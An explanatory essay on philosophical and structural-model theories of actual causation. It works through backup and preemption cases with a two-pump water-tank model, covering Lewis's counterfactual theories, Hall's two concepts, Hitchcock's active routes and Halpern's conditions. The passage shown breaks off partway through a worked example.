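# Judging whether a decision caused an outcome when a backup would have produced it: counterfactual dependence and interventionist causal models

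## What does it mean to cause something that would have happened anyway?

Theories of causation try to explain what makes a claim like "the drought caused the famine" true. One old answer is that a cause makes a difference, so without the drought there would have been no famine. David Hume stated this idea in 1748 ("if the first object had not been, the second never had existed"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he never developed it, and the best-known and most fully developed theory of this kind is the one the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had things been different. An outcome depends counterfactually on a decision if it would not have occurred had the decision been different. The but-for test checks for this dependence by considering whether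 the outcome would have occurred but for the decision.

In most everyday cases, the but-for test matches people's ordinary judgments, but it goes wrong when a backup is available. For example, suppose a water tank has two pumps. A controller, which may be a person or a program, decides whether to start the main pump. A standby pump starts automatically if it is ready and the main pump is not running. The standby is ready, but the controller starts the main pump, which fills the tank. If the controller had left the main pump off, the standby would have filled the tank instead. The filling therefore does not depend on the controller's decision, so by the but-for test the decision did not cause it. Yet all the water came through the main pump, which ran because the controller started it.

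Nearly everyone who considers cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome counts what actually produced it as a cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), which lists Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens as dissenters. If the majority is right, something can cause an outcome without being necessary for it.

### The pumps as a causal model

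A structural causal model makes the example exact. It is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value, usually from the values of others. Five variables will do here, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the controller starts the main pump
- R: the standby pump is ready
- H: the main pump runs
- K: the standby pump runs
- Y: the tank fills

Three equations connect them:

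- H = A
- K = R and not H
- Y = H or K

A and R get their values from outside the model, which makes them exogenous. The equations then determine the values of the other three variables, which are endogenous.

| A | R | H | K | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row describes tonight. If the decision had been different and the standby were still ready, the result would be the third row, where a different pump fills the tank. If the standby is out of order, the comparison is between the second and fourth rows, and whether the tank is full depends on the decision.

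Dropping H and K from the model removes the information that one pump ran and the other did not. The simpler equation Y = A or R still gives the correct value of Y in every row, but A and R then have the same relation to the tank.

The equals sign in H = A is slightly misleading, because the decision determines whether the pump runs, but jamming the pump would not change the decision. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock interpret each equation as a set of counterfactuals, one for every combination of values on its right-hand side. The equation for K contains four, including "if the standby were ready and the main pump were not running, the standby would run". The model also assumes many background conditions, such as electricity and water at the intake.

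The model's graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation mentions it: A → H, H → K, R → K, H → Y and K → Y. Two routes lead from the decision to the tank, one through the main pump alone and one through the main pump and then the standby. When R = 1, the routes cancel out, because starting the main pump fills the tank along the first route and, along the second, keeps the standby from filling it. The graph alone does not show this, since an arrow from H to K looks the same whether the main pump starts the standby or prevents it from starting.

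An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value by replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others as they are. On tonight's facts, do(H = 0) replaces H = A with H = 0. When the equations are solved again, A is still 1, K becomes 1, and Y is 1. In the graph, the arrow from A to H disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the same operation with a gas grill, where someone sets the height of the flame by pouring in kerosene and lighting it, whatever the knob and the igniter are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention in this sense is a causal process that comes from outside in the right way and has no essential connection with human action, so a blown fuse can be an intervention just as a person pulling the plug can.

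The intervention do(H = 0) affects only H and the variables downstream of it, so one cannot infer from it that the controller decided differently. It also assumes that something could break one equation without changing the others, a property called modularity. If both pumps share a fuse, pulling the fuse is not an intervention on H in this model, because it also breaks the equation for K. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has questioned whether causal systems have to be modular.

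Interventions make the but-for test precise. A variable X passes the test for an outcome if the outcome in fact occurs and there is some value x such that it would not occur under do(X = x). *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) treats this test as the basis of the other definitions in this tradition. On tonight's facts, the tank fills under do(A = 0). It also fills under do(H = 0), because the standby takes over, and under any intervention on R or K alone. No variable except Y itself passes, so the test identifies nothing that caused the tank to fill.

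Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the counterfactual test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but he thinks it recognises too few causes. He adds that the result can depend on what else a person could have done, even if the actual events are the same. In his example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, her act passes the test, because Bob would have survived Jane's half dose. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, the two halves would still have killed him, and neither woman's act passes.

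### Preemption, overdetermination and switches

The pumps are a case of preemption, in which one route produces the outcome and in doing so stops a backup from producing it. Philosophers classify such cases by when the backup is stopped.

In early preemption, something stops the backup before the outcome is under way. For example, Billy and Suzy both have a grievance against a neighbour. Billy tells Suzy that he will throw a rock at the man's window, so she stays at home to establish an alibi instead of throwing one herself, and Billy breaks the window. Once Suzy is at home, she can no longer break the window, so it would stay intact if Billy's rock fell short.

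In late preemption, nothing stops the backup until the outcome itself occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. Taking Suzy's rock out of the air at any moment before the shattering would not have saved the bottle.

By this measure tonight's pumps belong with the late cases, although the standby never starts, because it stays ready while the main pump runs and would finish filling the tank if the main pump stopped halfway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactual theories gives equations for the two rocks that have the same form as those for the pumps, with Suzy's throw in place of the controller's decision and Billy's in place of the standby's readiness. A small change to the wiring would produce an early case. If the standby checks only once,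 at the moment of the decision, and locks itself off for the night if the controller has started the main pump, its equation becomes K = R and not A. Now do(H = 0) leaves the tank empty, because the standby is already locked off when the main pump breaks down. The filling now depends on the main pump's running, though still not on the decision.

In late cases, the cause need not make the outcome happen sooner, although Suzy's rock does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the metaphysics of causation describes a cancer patient, Quentin, whose chemotherapy weakens his immune system, so that he catches flu and dies of pneumonia in February. Without the treatment, the cancer would have killed him in January. The treatment seems to have led to his death even though it delayed it.

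People's judgements are also less stable when the effect is that something does *not* happen. In one example, James Bond shoots down a missile heading for a compound that has its own perfectly reliable missile defence. Many people are at first inclined to say that Bond didn't prevent the compound's destruction, but they find it natural to answer "Bond" when asked whether he or the defence system prevented it. The near-consensus about preemption may therefore depend partly on the choice of examples, most of which end with something visibly breaking.

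In symmetric overdetermination, by contrast, two routes both run to completion, and either alone would have produced the outcome. Suppose Billy's and Suzy's rocks hit a window at the same instant, and either alone would have broken it. For the pumps, suppose an electrician has miswired the standby so that it starts whenever it is ready, which changes its equation to K = R. Both pumps run, and either could have filled the tank alone, so neither passes the but-for test. Neither route stopped the other, so there is no reason to credit one over the other. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about such cases, which therefore make poor tests of a theory. Others count both throws as causes.

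Finally, a switch is a choice that determines how an outcome comes about, but not whether it does. A lamp has a left and a right bulb, and a switch sends power to one or the other. Filipa flips the switch to the right, Phoebe turns on the power, the right bulb lights, and the room is bright. Phoebe's act caused the room to be bright, but most people feel that Filipa's only caused the light to come from the right. Yet whether an act is a cause can depend on the condition of a route that wasn't used. If the left bulb had burnt out, Filipa's flip would have been needed to light the room, and it does then look like a cause, even though everything on the path from her finger to the right bulb is the same.

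Filipa's case is hard to distinguish from the controller's. F stands for her flip and P for the power. The right bulb lights if P and F, the left bulb lights if P and not F, and the room is bright if either bulb lights. With P set to 1, these are the same equations as for the standby that checks only once, with R set to 1. The difference between the cases must lie in what those settings hide. Both bulbs need the power that Phoebe turned on, whereas the main pump doesn't need the standby to be ready. Any definition that counts the controller as a cause but not Filipa must capture that difference.

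### Two questions about one act

Some of the puzzlement comes from asking two questions at once. The first, whether this act brought about the outcome, is about actual causation, also called token causation, which relates one particular event to another that it in fact produced. The second, whether the agent's choice of act matters to the outcome, is about causal influence, which holds when whether or how one thing happens makes a difference to whether or how another does. "How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows" is a claim about causal influence, and it can be true of a plant that nobody has watered yet.

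The controller's decision brought about the filling of the tank tonight, but the tank would have filled whichever way the decision went. The decision did affect other things, such as which pump has the extra hours of wear. If the standby had been out of order, the decision would have brought about the filling and also made a difference to whether it happened. The standby's readiness (R) did neither tonight, even though the graph has a path from R to Y. An arrow means that changing the first variable would change the second under some setting of the other variables, and tonight's setting was not one of those.

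Both questions concern this tank on this night, not pumps in general, which is why Hitchcock objects to treating "token causation" as just another name for actual causation. Baumgartner and Glynn (2013), in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, summarise his distinction: actual causation is retrospective and serves to assign responsibility, while the causal notion used in deciding is prospective and runs from possible acts to their effects. If a controller knows that the standby is ready, the choice makes no difference to whether the tank fills, but an inspector who arrives the next morning can still ask what filled it, and that question has an answer.

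### Counterfactuals on both sides

Counterfactual and interventionist accounts both deal with what would have happened, although their names suggest that only the first does. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl present their structural equations as a way to model counterfactuals, and Baumgartner and Glynn count such approaches as one branch of the tradition that Lewis began. Some writers instead read the equations as mechanisms or law-like regularities, but the calculations come out the same. The important distinction is between plain dependence and dependence that appears when one holds other parts of the model fixed.

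The conditional "If the controller had not started the main pump, the tank would not have filled" is false, because do(A = 0) brings in the standby and gives Y = 1. It becomes true if we add "and the standby had still not run", because do(A = 0, K = 0) gives Y = 0. The added clause is less arbitrary than it may look, because the standby did not in fact run. Holding K at 0 therefore changes nothing while the main pump is running. It makes a difference only when we suppose the decision reversed, where it keeps the standby from filling the tank and so isolates the decision's own contribution.

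The same procedure does not count the backup as a cause. If we hold the main pump at its actual value, H = 1, the tank fills whether we set the standby's readiness to 1 or 0. The procedure therefore distinguishes the pump that filled the tank from the standby, which the but-for test could not do.

Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the general strategy as a search for hidden counterfactual dependence by testing under some contingency, actual or not. The miswired case requires a contingency that was not actual. Both pumps ran, so K was 1, and if one holds it at 1, the outcome still does not depend on the decision. Dependence appears only if one holds the standby at 0, a value it did not have that night. Definitions such as Halpern and Pearl's have to specify which variables one may hold fixed and whether they must keep their actual values.

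## Can counterfactual dependence be repaired to recognise a cause that had a backup?

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) already allowed for backups by treating the but-for test as sufficient for causation but not necessary. If the tank would have stayed empty without the controller's decision, the decision caused it to fill, but a decision can also cause something that would have happened anyway. Lewis revised the theory in 1986 and again in 2000 because it still failed in some cases with backups.

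### Closest worlds and chains of dependence

Lewis starts by defining when a counterfactual is true. He ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A had been true, C would have been true" holds if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. (It also holds, trivially, if A is impossible.) To find out what would have happened if the controller had left the main pump off, we look at worlds where it was left off and as little else as possible differs from ours. In those worlds the standby is still ready and works as intended, so the tank fills.

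Lewis then defines one actual event as causally dependent on another if the two are distinct and the first would not have occurred without the second. The events must be distinct because a person cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", yet saying it does not cause saying it loudly. A causal chain is a series of actual events in which each depends causally on the one before, and one event causes another if a chain leads from the first to the second.

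Tracing the chain of dependence identifies the cause in early preemption. If the standby locks itself off once the controller has started the main pump, the tank's filling does not depend on the decision. But the main pump's running depends on the decision, and the filling depends on the main pump's running because the standby can no longer take over. These two steps make the decision a cause. No such chain connects the standby's readiness to the full tank, because none of the events that led to the filling depended on that readiness.

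In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis (1986) uses diagrams of neurons to explain that the middle event has to come at the right stage. In the pump case, an event before the lock-off comes too early, because the standby could still make up for its absence. The water reaching the halfway mark comes too late. It does not depend on the decision, because the standby would also have raised the water that far.

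The second step depends on Lewis's rule that an analysis of causation must not use backtracking, which is reasoning from an event back to a difference in its causes. Under this rule, in the closest world where the main pump does not run, the controller still signals it to start, but the pump fails to respond. The intervention do(H = 0) gives the same result. If backtracking were allowed, one could object that if the main pump had not run, it would have been because the controller had not started it, and the standby would then have filled the tank.

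Lewis needs the ban for other cases too. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm. If we could reason from "no fall" back to "no low pressure" and forward to "no storm", the barometer's fall would count as a cause of the storm. Requiring causes to come before their effects would not help, because the barometer falls before the storm.

Lewis justifies the ban by saying that the closest worlds match ours exactly until just before the event in question, then diverge through a "small miracle", a minor local breach of the actual laws. He later explained why a match with the actual past should count for more than a match with the actual future: events leave many traces, so a world without the event but with the same later history would need a separate miracle for each trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactual theories sets out Adam Elga's objection,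 in which Gretta cracks an egg and fries it. If we change a few molecules just after the frying, keep the later history, and run the laws backwards, we get a past in which a rotten egg gradually became fresh in the pan and nobody cracked it. This past is extremely improbable but breaks no law, so a single small miracle is enough. If Elga is right, Lewis can keep the ban but cannot derive it from similarity in the way he hoped. Structural models avoid the difficulty only because their equations have a direction from the outset.

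Chains can also connect an act to an outcome that the act made less likely. When events happen by chance, Lewis counts one event as depending on another if the first would have had a much lower chance of happening without the second. Suppose the main pump is old and fills the tank on 60 per cent of nights, while the standby would fill it on 95 per cent. Starting the main pump locks off the standby, so the controller's decision lowers the chance of a full tank from 95 to 60 per cent. If the main pump keeps running and fills the tank, the decision still caused the filling, because it raised the chance that the main pump would be running at midnight, and by then a full tank was very unlikely without that pump.

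But an event can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, imagines two terrorists who put unreliable bombs on two different flights. One bomb explodes, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The other bomb also raised the chance of that headline but did not cause it. Lewis wanted to count only events that raised the chance of the chain that actually produced the effect, but he admitted that he could not state this condition without circularity.

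### The price of chains

Chains of dependence make causation transitive: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. An example from Michael McDermott shows how this can give odd results. A dog bites off a right-handed man's right forefinger, so he sets off a bomb with his left hand. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and his using it caused the explosion. Lewis accepts that the bite therefore caused the explosion. He thinks people resist this conclusion because dog bites don't generally help bombers, or because the bomb would have gone off anyway, and he points out that historians routinely trace such causal chains.

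The same reasoning makes Filipa's flip a cause of the room being bright. Her flip caused the right bulb to light, and once the switch pointed right, the room would have been dark without that bulb. Lewis accepts that switches are causes, so his theory does not account for the difference most people feel between Filipa and the controller.

Cei Maslen's contrastive account correctly excludes Filipa as a cause of the room being bright, but unfortunately it also excludes the controller as a cause of the tank being full if we choose the contrasts in the same way. Maslen takes causal claims to have the form "this rather than that caused this rather than that", and a chain holds only if the contrasts match where its links meet. Filipa caused the right bulb to light rather than the left, whereas the room is bright because some bulb lit rather than none. The contrasts don't match, so the chain fails.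 The controller's chain fails for the same reason, since the controller caused the main pump to run rather than the standby, whereas the tank is full because some pump ran rather than none.

### Why a late backup breaks the chain

Tonight's standby, by contrast, stays ready until the tank is full. The main pump's running still depends on the decision, but the filling does not depend on the main pump's running or on any later event on its route, because the standby could make up for the loss of any of them. Suzy's rock presents the same problem, because Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks.

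Lewis called some far-fetched cases "spoils to the victor", such as one with infinitely many backups, each cut off closer to the effect than the last. He was willing to accept whatever the best theory of ordinary cases implied about them. But late preemption is common, and nearly everyone gives the same answer about it, so he thought a theory had to get it right.

### Counting a later outcome as a different event

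A simple repair is to say that the backup would have produced a different event. Suppose the main pump fills the tank at 2:00 and the standby would have filled it at 2:05. If these are different events, the actual filling would not have occurred without the decision, so the decision passes the but-for test. Lewis calls an event fragile to the extent that it could not have occurred at another time or in another manner. Fragility is often a reasonable assumption. For example, hanging caused the outlaw Ned Kelly's death even though he would have died eventually anyway, because that later death would have been a different event.

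For close calls, however, events would have to be extremely fragile, and people don't usually treat them that way. Lewis once postponed a seminar from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to happen. Extreme fragility also makes too many things count as causes. In an example from the postscripts, Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly changes the time of his death, so the dinner counts as a cause of death. Similarly, a soldier who refused to shoot in a firing squad counts as a cause of the death if his bullet, the ninth, would have made a tiny difference to it.

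A less strict standard for what counts as a different event may pick the wrong cause. Suppose the standby would have filled the tank one second later than the main pump did, and that keeping the standby ready uses current, which slows the main pump and delays the filling by three seconds. If the timing must differ by at least two seconds to make a different event, the filling depends on the standby's readiness but not on the controller's decision. Lowering the threshold to half a second makes it depend on both, and no threshold makes it depend on the decision alone. Lewis concluded that the approach needed a double standard, strict for real causes and lenient for irrelevant factors, but he didn't know how to state one without already knowing which were which.

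### Quasi-dependence

In the postscripts, Lewis cautiously preferred another repair, based on the idea that whether a process is causal depends only on what it is like in itself and on the laws of nature, not on what is nearby. If the events that lead tonight from the decision through the main pump to the full tank occurred in a waterworks with no standby, the filling would depend on the decision. Lewis says that an effect quasi-depends on an earlier event if the process joining them is intrinsically like processes that show dependence in the great majority of other surroundings. He then allows causal chains to include steps of quasi-dependence.

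This gives the right answer about tonight's pumps. The decision is a cause because the outcome would depend on it if the same process occurred without the idle standby. The standby's readiness is not a cause, because no process ran from the standby to the tank. In the miswired system, where both pumps run, both count as causes, because the outcome would depend on either process if the other were absent.

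Trumping preemption is a counterexample to quasi-dependence. Jonathan Schaffer discovered this kind of case, and Bas van Fraassen supplied the best-known example. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank if orders conflict, advance. They seem to advance because of the major's order. Yet the sergeant's order may set off a process that leads to their advance, just as it would if he alone had given the order. That process would be intrinsically like one in which the advance does depend on his order, so quasi-dependence would count his order as a cause too.

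One could object that hearing the major probably blocks the sergeant's signal somewhere in each soldier's brain, which would make this ordinary preemption. Lewis replies that we don't know this, and that an example involving magic can rule it out. Suppose the laws of magic say that the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell in the morning to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell in the evening. At midnight Merlin's spell turns the prince into a frog, with no intermediate steps to interrupt. The strength of this example depends on whether a theory of causation has to cover magic. Lewis thought it did, because people have no trouble understanding such stories.

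In the journal version of *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) rejects quasi-dependence solely because of trumping. The full lectures add an objection whose example does not involve magic. Billy, now the pilot of an escort fighter, shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. Without Billy, the target would have survived. This is called double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. But if the interceptor had been about to receive an order to turn back, the bombing would not have depended on Billy, even though his actions and the bomber's flight would have been the same. Whether he made a difference therefore depended on things other than his actions and the bomber's flight, and no continuous process ran from his shot to the bombing that a comparison case could copy.

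Williamson (2020), in *Fragility Influence and Intrinsicality*, still defends quasi-dependence, arguing that any correct account of causation must respect the intrinsic character of causal processes. Quasi-dependence handles the cases of the pumps and the rocks, but it doesn't explain Billy's shot.

### Causation as influence

Lewis's last theory generalises a proposal by L. A. Paul that an event is a cause if, without it, the effect would have occurred later or not at all. Suzy's throw counts as a cause on Paul's proposal because it hastened the shattering. Lewis saw no reason to favour hastening an effect over delaying it, or to treat time as more important than manner, so he also included delays and changes in how the effect occurs.

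Lewis defines an alteration of an event as a precisely specified version of it, or a similar event in its place, that differs slightly in time or manner. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations of the first, none too far from what actually happened, would have led to various alterations of the second. One event causes another if a chain of such influence connects them. Lewis compares this to finding out how a machine works by wiggling one part at a time and seeing what else wiggles. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but they would have ignored the same order from the sergeant. Merlin's spell also passes this test, but Morgana's does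 not.

Simon Keller objected with a different pair of orders. Both officers shout "Retreat!", and the soldiers, who know that the sergeant is better placed to see danger, retreat because of him. If he had shouted anything else, they would not have inferred any danger and would have obeyed the major. Lewis replied that we should hold fixed the soldiers' thought that this is a time to obey the sergeant. This gives the right answer, but it holds fixed a thought that a different order would not have prompted. Interventionist models make this method systematic.

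Suppose the pumps are identical, the standby cuts in without delay, and the controller has only an on/off button. Pressing the button earlier, later or not at all makes no difference to when the tank fills, so the decision does not influence the filling directly. But it does influence whether and when the main pump runs, and the main pump's running influences the filling. The standby responds only if the main pump stops, so if the main pump had run at half speed, the standby would have stayed off and the tank would have filled later. The decision is therefore a cause of the filling through a chain of two steps.

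If the standby pump instead makes up any shortfall in the flow, no change to the main pump affects when or whether the tank fills, so the chain loses its second step even though the main pump still supplies all the water. We could restore that step by counting the water's route as part of how the tank fills, but by the same standard Filipa's flip directly influences the room's being bright, because the light comes from the right.

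This resembles an example by Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist reads Jones's brain and stands ready to take control if he is about to do something she doesn't want. He does what she wants, so she does nothing. Lewis's theory counts Jones's initial brain state as a cause because at some later stage she can no longer step in, and an event at that stage completes the chain. With the improved standby there is no such stage. Philosophers still dispute such cases (Jovanovic 2025, *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*).

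Two further objections concern how much influence is enough. If Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have broken the bottle, so Lewis has to exclude that alteration as too distant, but he offers no measure of distance. He hoped that the vagueness of his definition would match the vagueness of the word "cause". The second objection is that Boddie's dinner again counts as a cause of his death, because it influenced when he died. In Jonathan Bennett's similar example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. People agree that the rain caused the delay, but many deny that it caused the fire. Lewis could reply that we ignore small amounts of influence, but a month's delay is not small.

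### One word for two relations

Ned Hall drew a different lesson from these failures. Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, examines five claims about causation that all seem true:

- Dependence: if an event would not have occurred without another, distinct event, the second caused it.
- Omissions: a failure to act can be a cause.
- Transitivity: a cause of a cause is a cause.
- Locality: a continuous series of events connects causes to their effects.
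- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends only on its own character and the laws.

These theses conflict in cases of double prevention. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so the shot is a cause according to Dependence. But no continuous series of events connects the two, and whether the shot made a difference depended on the interceptor's orders. Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations. One is counterfactual dependence, for which Dependence and Omissions are true. The other is production, in which one event brings about another through connected intermediate events, and for which Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true.

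Production and dependence can each occur without the other. The controller produced the filling tonight, but the filling did not depend on the decision. Suppose a guard also stopped a vandal who was about to cut the power to both pumps. The filling depended on the guard, but she did not produce it, because nothing passed from her to the tank.

Hall's view helps explain why the repairs kept failing. Lewis was looking for one relation that would cover both the controller and the guard. Quasi-dependence, which assumes Intrinsicness, works for the controller but fails for cases like the guard's, while plain dependence does the reverse. Lewis resisted the division because he thought ordinary people take causation to be one thing, common to many different mechanisms. *Conceptual Analysis of Causation* (De Vreese and Weber, 2008) also criticises Hall's dualism, though it calls him probably the most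 influential pluralist about the concept at the time. Hall's account of production is the weaker half of his position. He offers only a speculative analysis, limited to deterministic laws without backward causation or action across a gap in time, and says he is much more confident of the distinction between production and dependence than of the analysis.

Tim Maudlin's objection goes further and questions whether causal judgements rest on dependence at all. Maudlin (2004), in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, describes a world with Newton's laws in which forces act only over extremely short distances. A particle P is at rest and later moves, and in between only one other particle, Q, has come close enough to affect it. We know for certain that the collision with Q set P moving. But we don't know what would have happened without Q, since the area might be full of equipment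 that was tracking Q and would have pushed P if Q had missed. Maudlin thinks we rely on laws that describe what a thing does if nothing disturbs it and what can make it depart from that default. P would have stayed at rest if undisturbed, and Q disturbed it.

Similarly, an inspector who reads the main pump's flow meter can tell what filled the tank without knowing that there is a standby. This is hard to reconcile with the view that "the decision caused the filling" simply means "without the decision, the tank would not have filled". It is less of a problem for the view that we should hold possible backups inactive, because the inspector knows that the tank would have stayed empty if the main pump had not run and nothing had replaced it. But that view has to explain why we may exclude the backups from the comparison, and Maudlin could reply that the explanation relies on our knowledge of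 defaults.

### What plain dependence still explains

A few philosophers think the search for repairs was a mistake. Coady (1999), in *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, argues that the debate was premature and that preemption had not refuted the simple theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Northcott (2021) for a similar view. Most of the field has moved to structural models. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main approaches gives a complete reductive analysis of causation, although some distinguish several useful causal concepts.

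A more modest defence of dependence treats it as an account of causal influence rather than actual causation. Lewis said that the simple analysis succeeds in describing "one kind of causation", and Williamson treats causation and causal influence as distinct phenomena. An account of influence that ignored the backup would be wrong about cases where the backup would have produced the same outcome.

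Some cases that caused trouble for Lewis's last theory also stop being problems. Boddie's dinner did influence when he died, and the December rain did influence when the forest burned. These results were unwelcome only because Lewis wanted to use chains of influence to determine what caused what. Without that aim, he would not need the chains, so the dog's bite could influence which hand set off the bomb without influencing whether it exploded.

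It is also easier to say which alterations are too distant, at least when someone is choosing, because the range is set by the acts available to them. Lewis described control in 1973 as a double dependence in which the outcome depends on what I do, and what I do depends on which outcome I want. By that standard, a controller with a standby pump ready controls which pump wears out but not whether the tank fills. Decision theories built on dependence rely on facts of this kind.

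## How does an interventionist model find the cause behind a backup?

An interventionist model of tonight's pumps gives two results, depending on what we hold fixed. If we change the decision and let everything downstream respond, the tank still fills, but if we change the decision and keep the standby at rest, as it actually was, the tank stays empty.

The first answer concerns the total effect of the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability defines the causal effect of a change in one variable on another as a difference between two interventions, in given background circumstances. For the pumps this is:

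Effect of A on Y = (Y under do(A = 1)) − (Y under do(A = 0))

When the standby is ready, the total effect is 1 − 1 = 0, which agrees with the but-for test. When it is out of order, the total effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If we know only that the standby is ready on nine nights in ten, the expected effect is 0.1.

Adding K = 0 to both interventions gives the second answer. It leaves only the effect through the main pump, which raises the difference to 1. People seem to use both calculations. In *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, Hitchcock (2001) notes that causal judgements sometimes follow the net effect along all routes and sometimes the effect along a single route.

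### Total, direct and contributing causes

James Woodward, who develops the interventionist account at length in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), has separate names for these relations:

- X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y.
- X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the model at some fixed value.
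- X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold the variables off that chain at some fixed values.

The main pump's running (H) is a direct cause of the tank's filling, but the decision (A) is not, because it makes no further difference once we fix whether each pump runs. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model contains. In the simpler model Y = A or R, which leaves out the pumps, the decision is a direct cause.

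Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, applies these terms to a neuron diagram whose equations match those of the standby that checks only once. The neuron in the controller's place is a total cause of the outcome but not a direct one. The decision can be a total cause even though its total effect is zero, because a total cause only has to make a difference in some circumstances, and the decision does so whenever the standby is out of order. If the standby could never be out of order, R would always be 1 and we could drop it from the model. No intervention on the decision alone would then change whether the tank fills, so the decision would no longer be a total cause. It would still be a contributing cause, because it makes a difference when K is held at 0.

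These terms describe what changing a variable could do under some settings of the others, so they don't identify which pump filled the tank tonight. The standby's readiness is also a total cause and a contributing cause, since it determines whether the tank fills when the main pump is off. A test for actual causation has to use the values the variables had tonight.

### Active routes

Hitchcock's version of the pump case involves two assassins. A trainee shoots the victim. His supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve, but does not fire. On Lewis's 1973 theory, the trainee's shot is a cause because an event in between, such as the bullet's flight, links it to the death. We have to imagine the bullet vanishing while the trainee still fires and the supervisor still holds back. Hitchcock doubts that people reason so elaborately to reach a judgement they make so easily. He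 proposes a simpler conditional: if the trainee had not shot, and the supervisor had still not shot, the victim would not have died.

Holding the supervisor's fire fixed serves the same purpose here as K = 0 does for the pumps. Hitchcock thought that philosophers had overlooked conditionals of this kind. They had drawn many neuron diagrams, but neither he nor anyone he asked had seen one in which a neuron affects another both directly and through a third, the simplest pattern that needs such a conditional.

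He uses these conditionals to define an active route. A route is a path of arrows from one variable to another. To test it, we hold any variables on other routes between the same two endpoints at their actual values and change the variable at the start. If the variable at the end changes too, the route is active. One event causes another if an active route connects them in an appropriate model.

The pump model has three routes to test:

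| Route | Held fixed | Change | Tank | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → H → Y | K = 0 | A = 0 | Empty | Yes |
| A → H → K → Y | Nothing | A = 0 | Full | No |
| R → K → Y | Nothing | R = 0 | Full | No |

The decision is a cause because its route through the main pump is active. The only route from the standby's readiness to the tank is inactive, so that readiness is not a cause.

Hitchcock's test succeeds where Lewis's chain of dependence failed because it requires only the fact that the standby did not run, not an intermediate event on which the filling depends. The test would even work for guns that killed at a distance with no bullet in between.

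Because Hitchcock doesn't use chains, he also has no reason to accept that causation is transitive, so he can avoid Lewis's conclusion that the dog's bite caused the explosion. In his model, the only route from the bite to the explosion goes through whether the bomber pushes the button with his right hand, pushes it with his left, or doesn't push it. This route is inactive because there is nothing off it to hold fixed, and the bomb explodes with or without the bite.

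However, testing one route at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the controller has a single button that starts two pumps, either of which can fill the tank, and there is no standby. If the controller had not pressed the button, the tank would have stayed empty, so pressing it passes even the but-for test. Yet neither route is active, because when we test the route through one pump, we have to keep the other running, and the tank fills anyway. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, raises this objection with a model of the same form. He could find no obvious repair that still used only actual values and single routes.

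### Halpern's three conditions

Halpern, a computer scientist, instead allows the test to hold any set of variables fixed, including none. His definition also allows a cause to consist of several variables together, so X below can stand for one variable or more. In a given model and with given exogenous values, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
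- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W and an alternative setting x′ such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The variables in W are called the witness, although Halpern also uses the term to include their values and the alternative setting x′. If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so everything that passes that test on its own is a cause, including pressing the button that starts two pumps.

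In Halpern's definition, only endogenous variables can be causes, but A and R are exogenous in the pump model. To apply the definition strictly, we give each of them an equation that copies its value from something outside the model, which doesn't change the calculations.

To test whether A = 1 caused Y = 1 tonight:

1. The controller started the main pump and the tank filled, so AC1 holds.
2. Choose K as the witness and hold it at its actual value, 0.
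3. Set A to 0. The equation H = A then gives H = 0.
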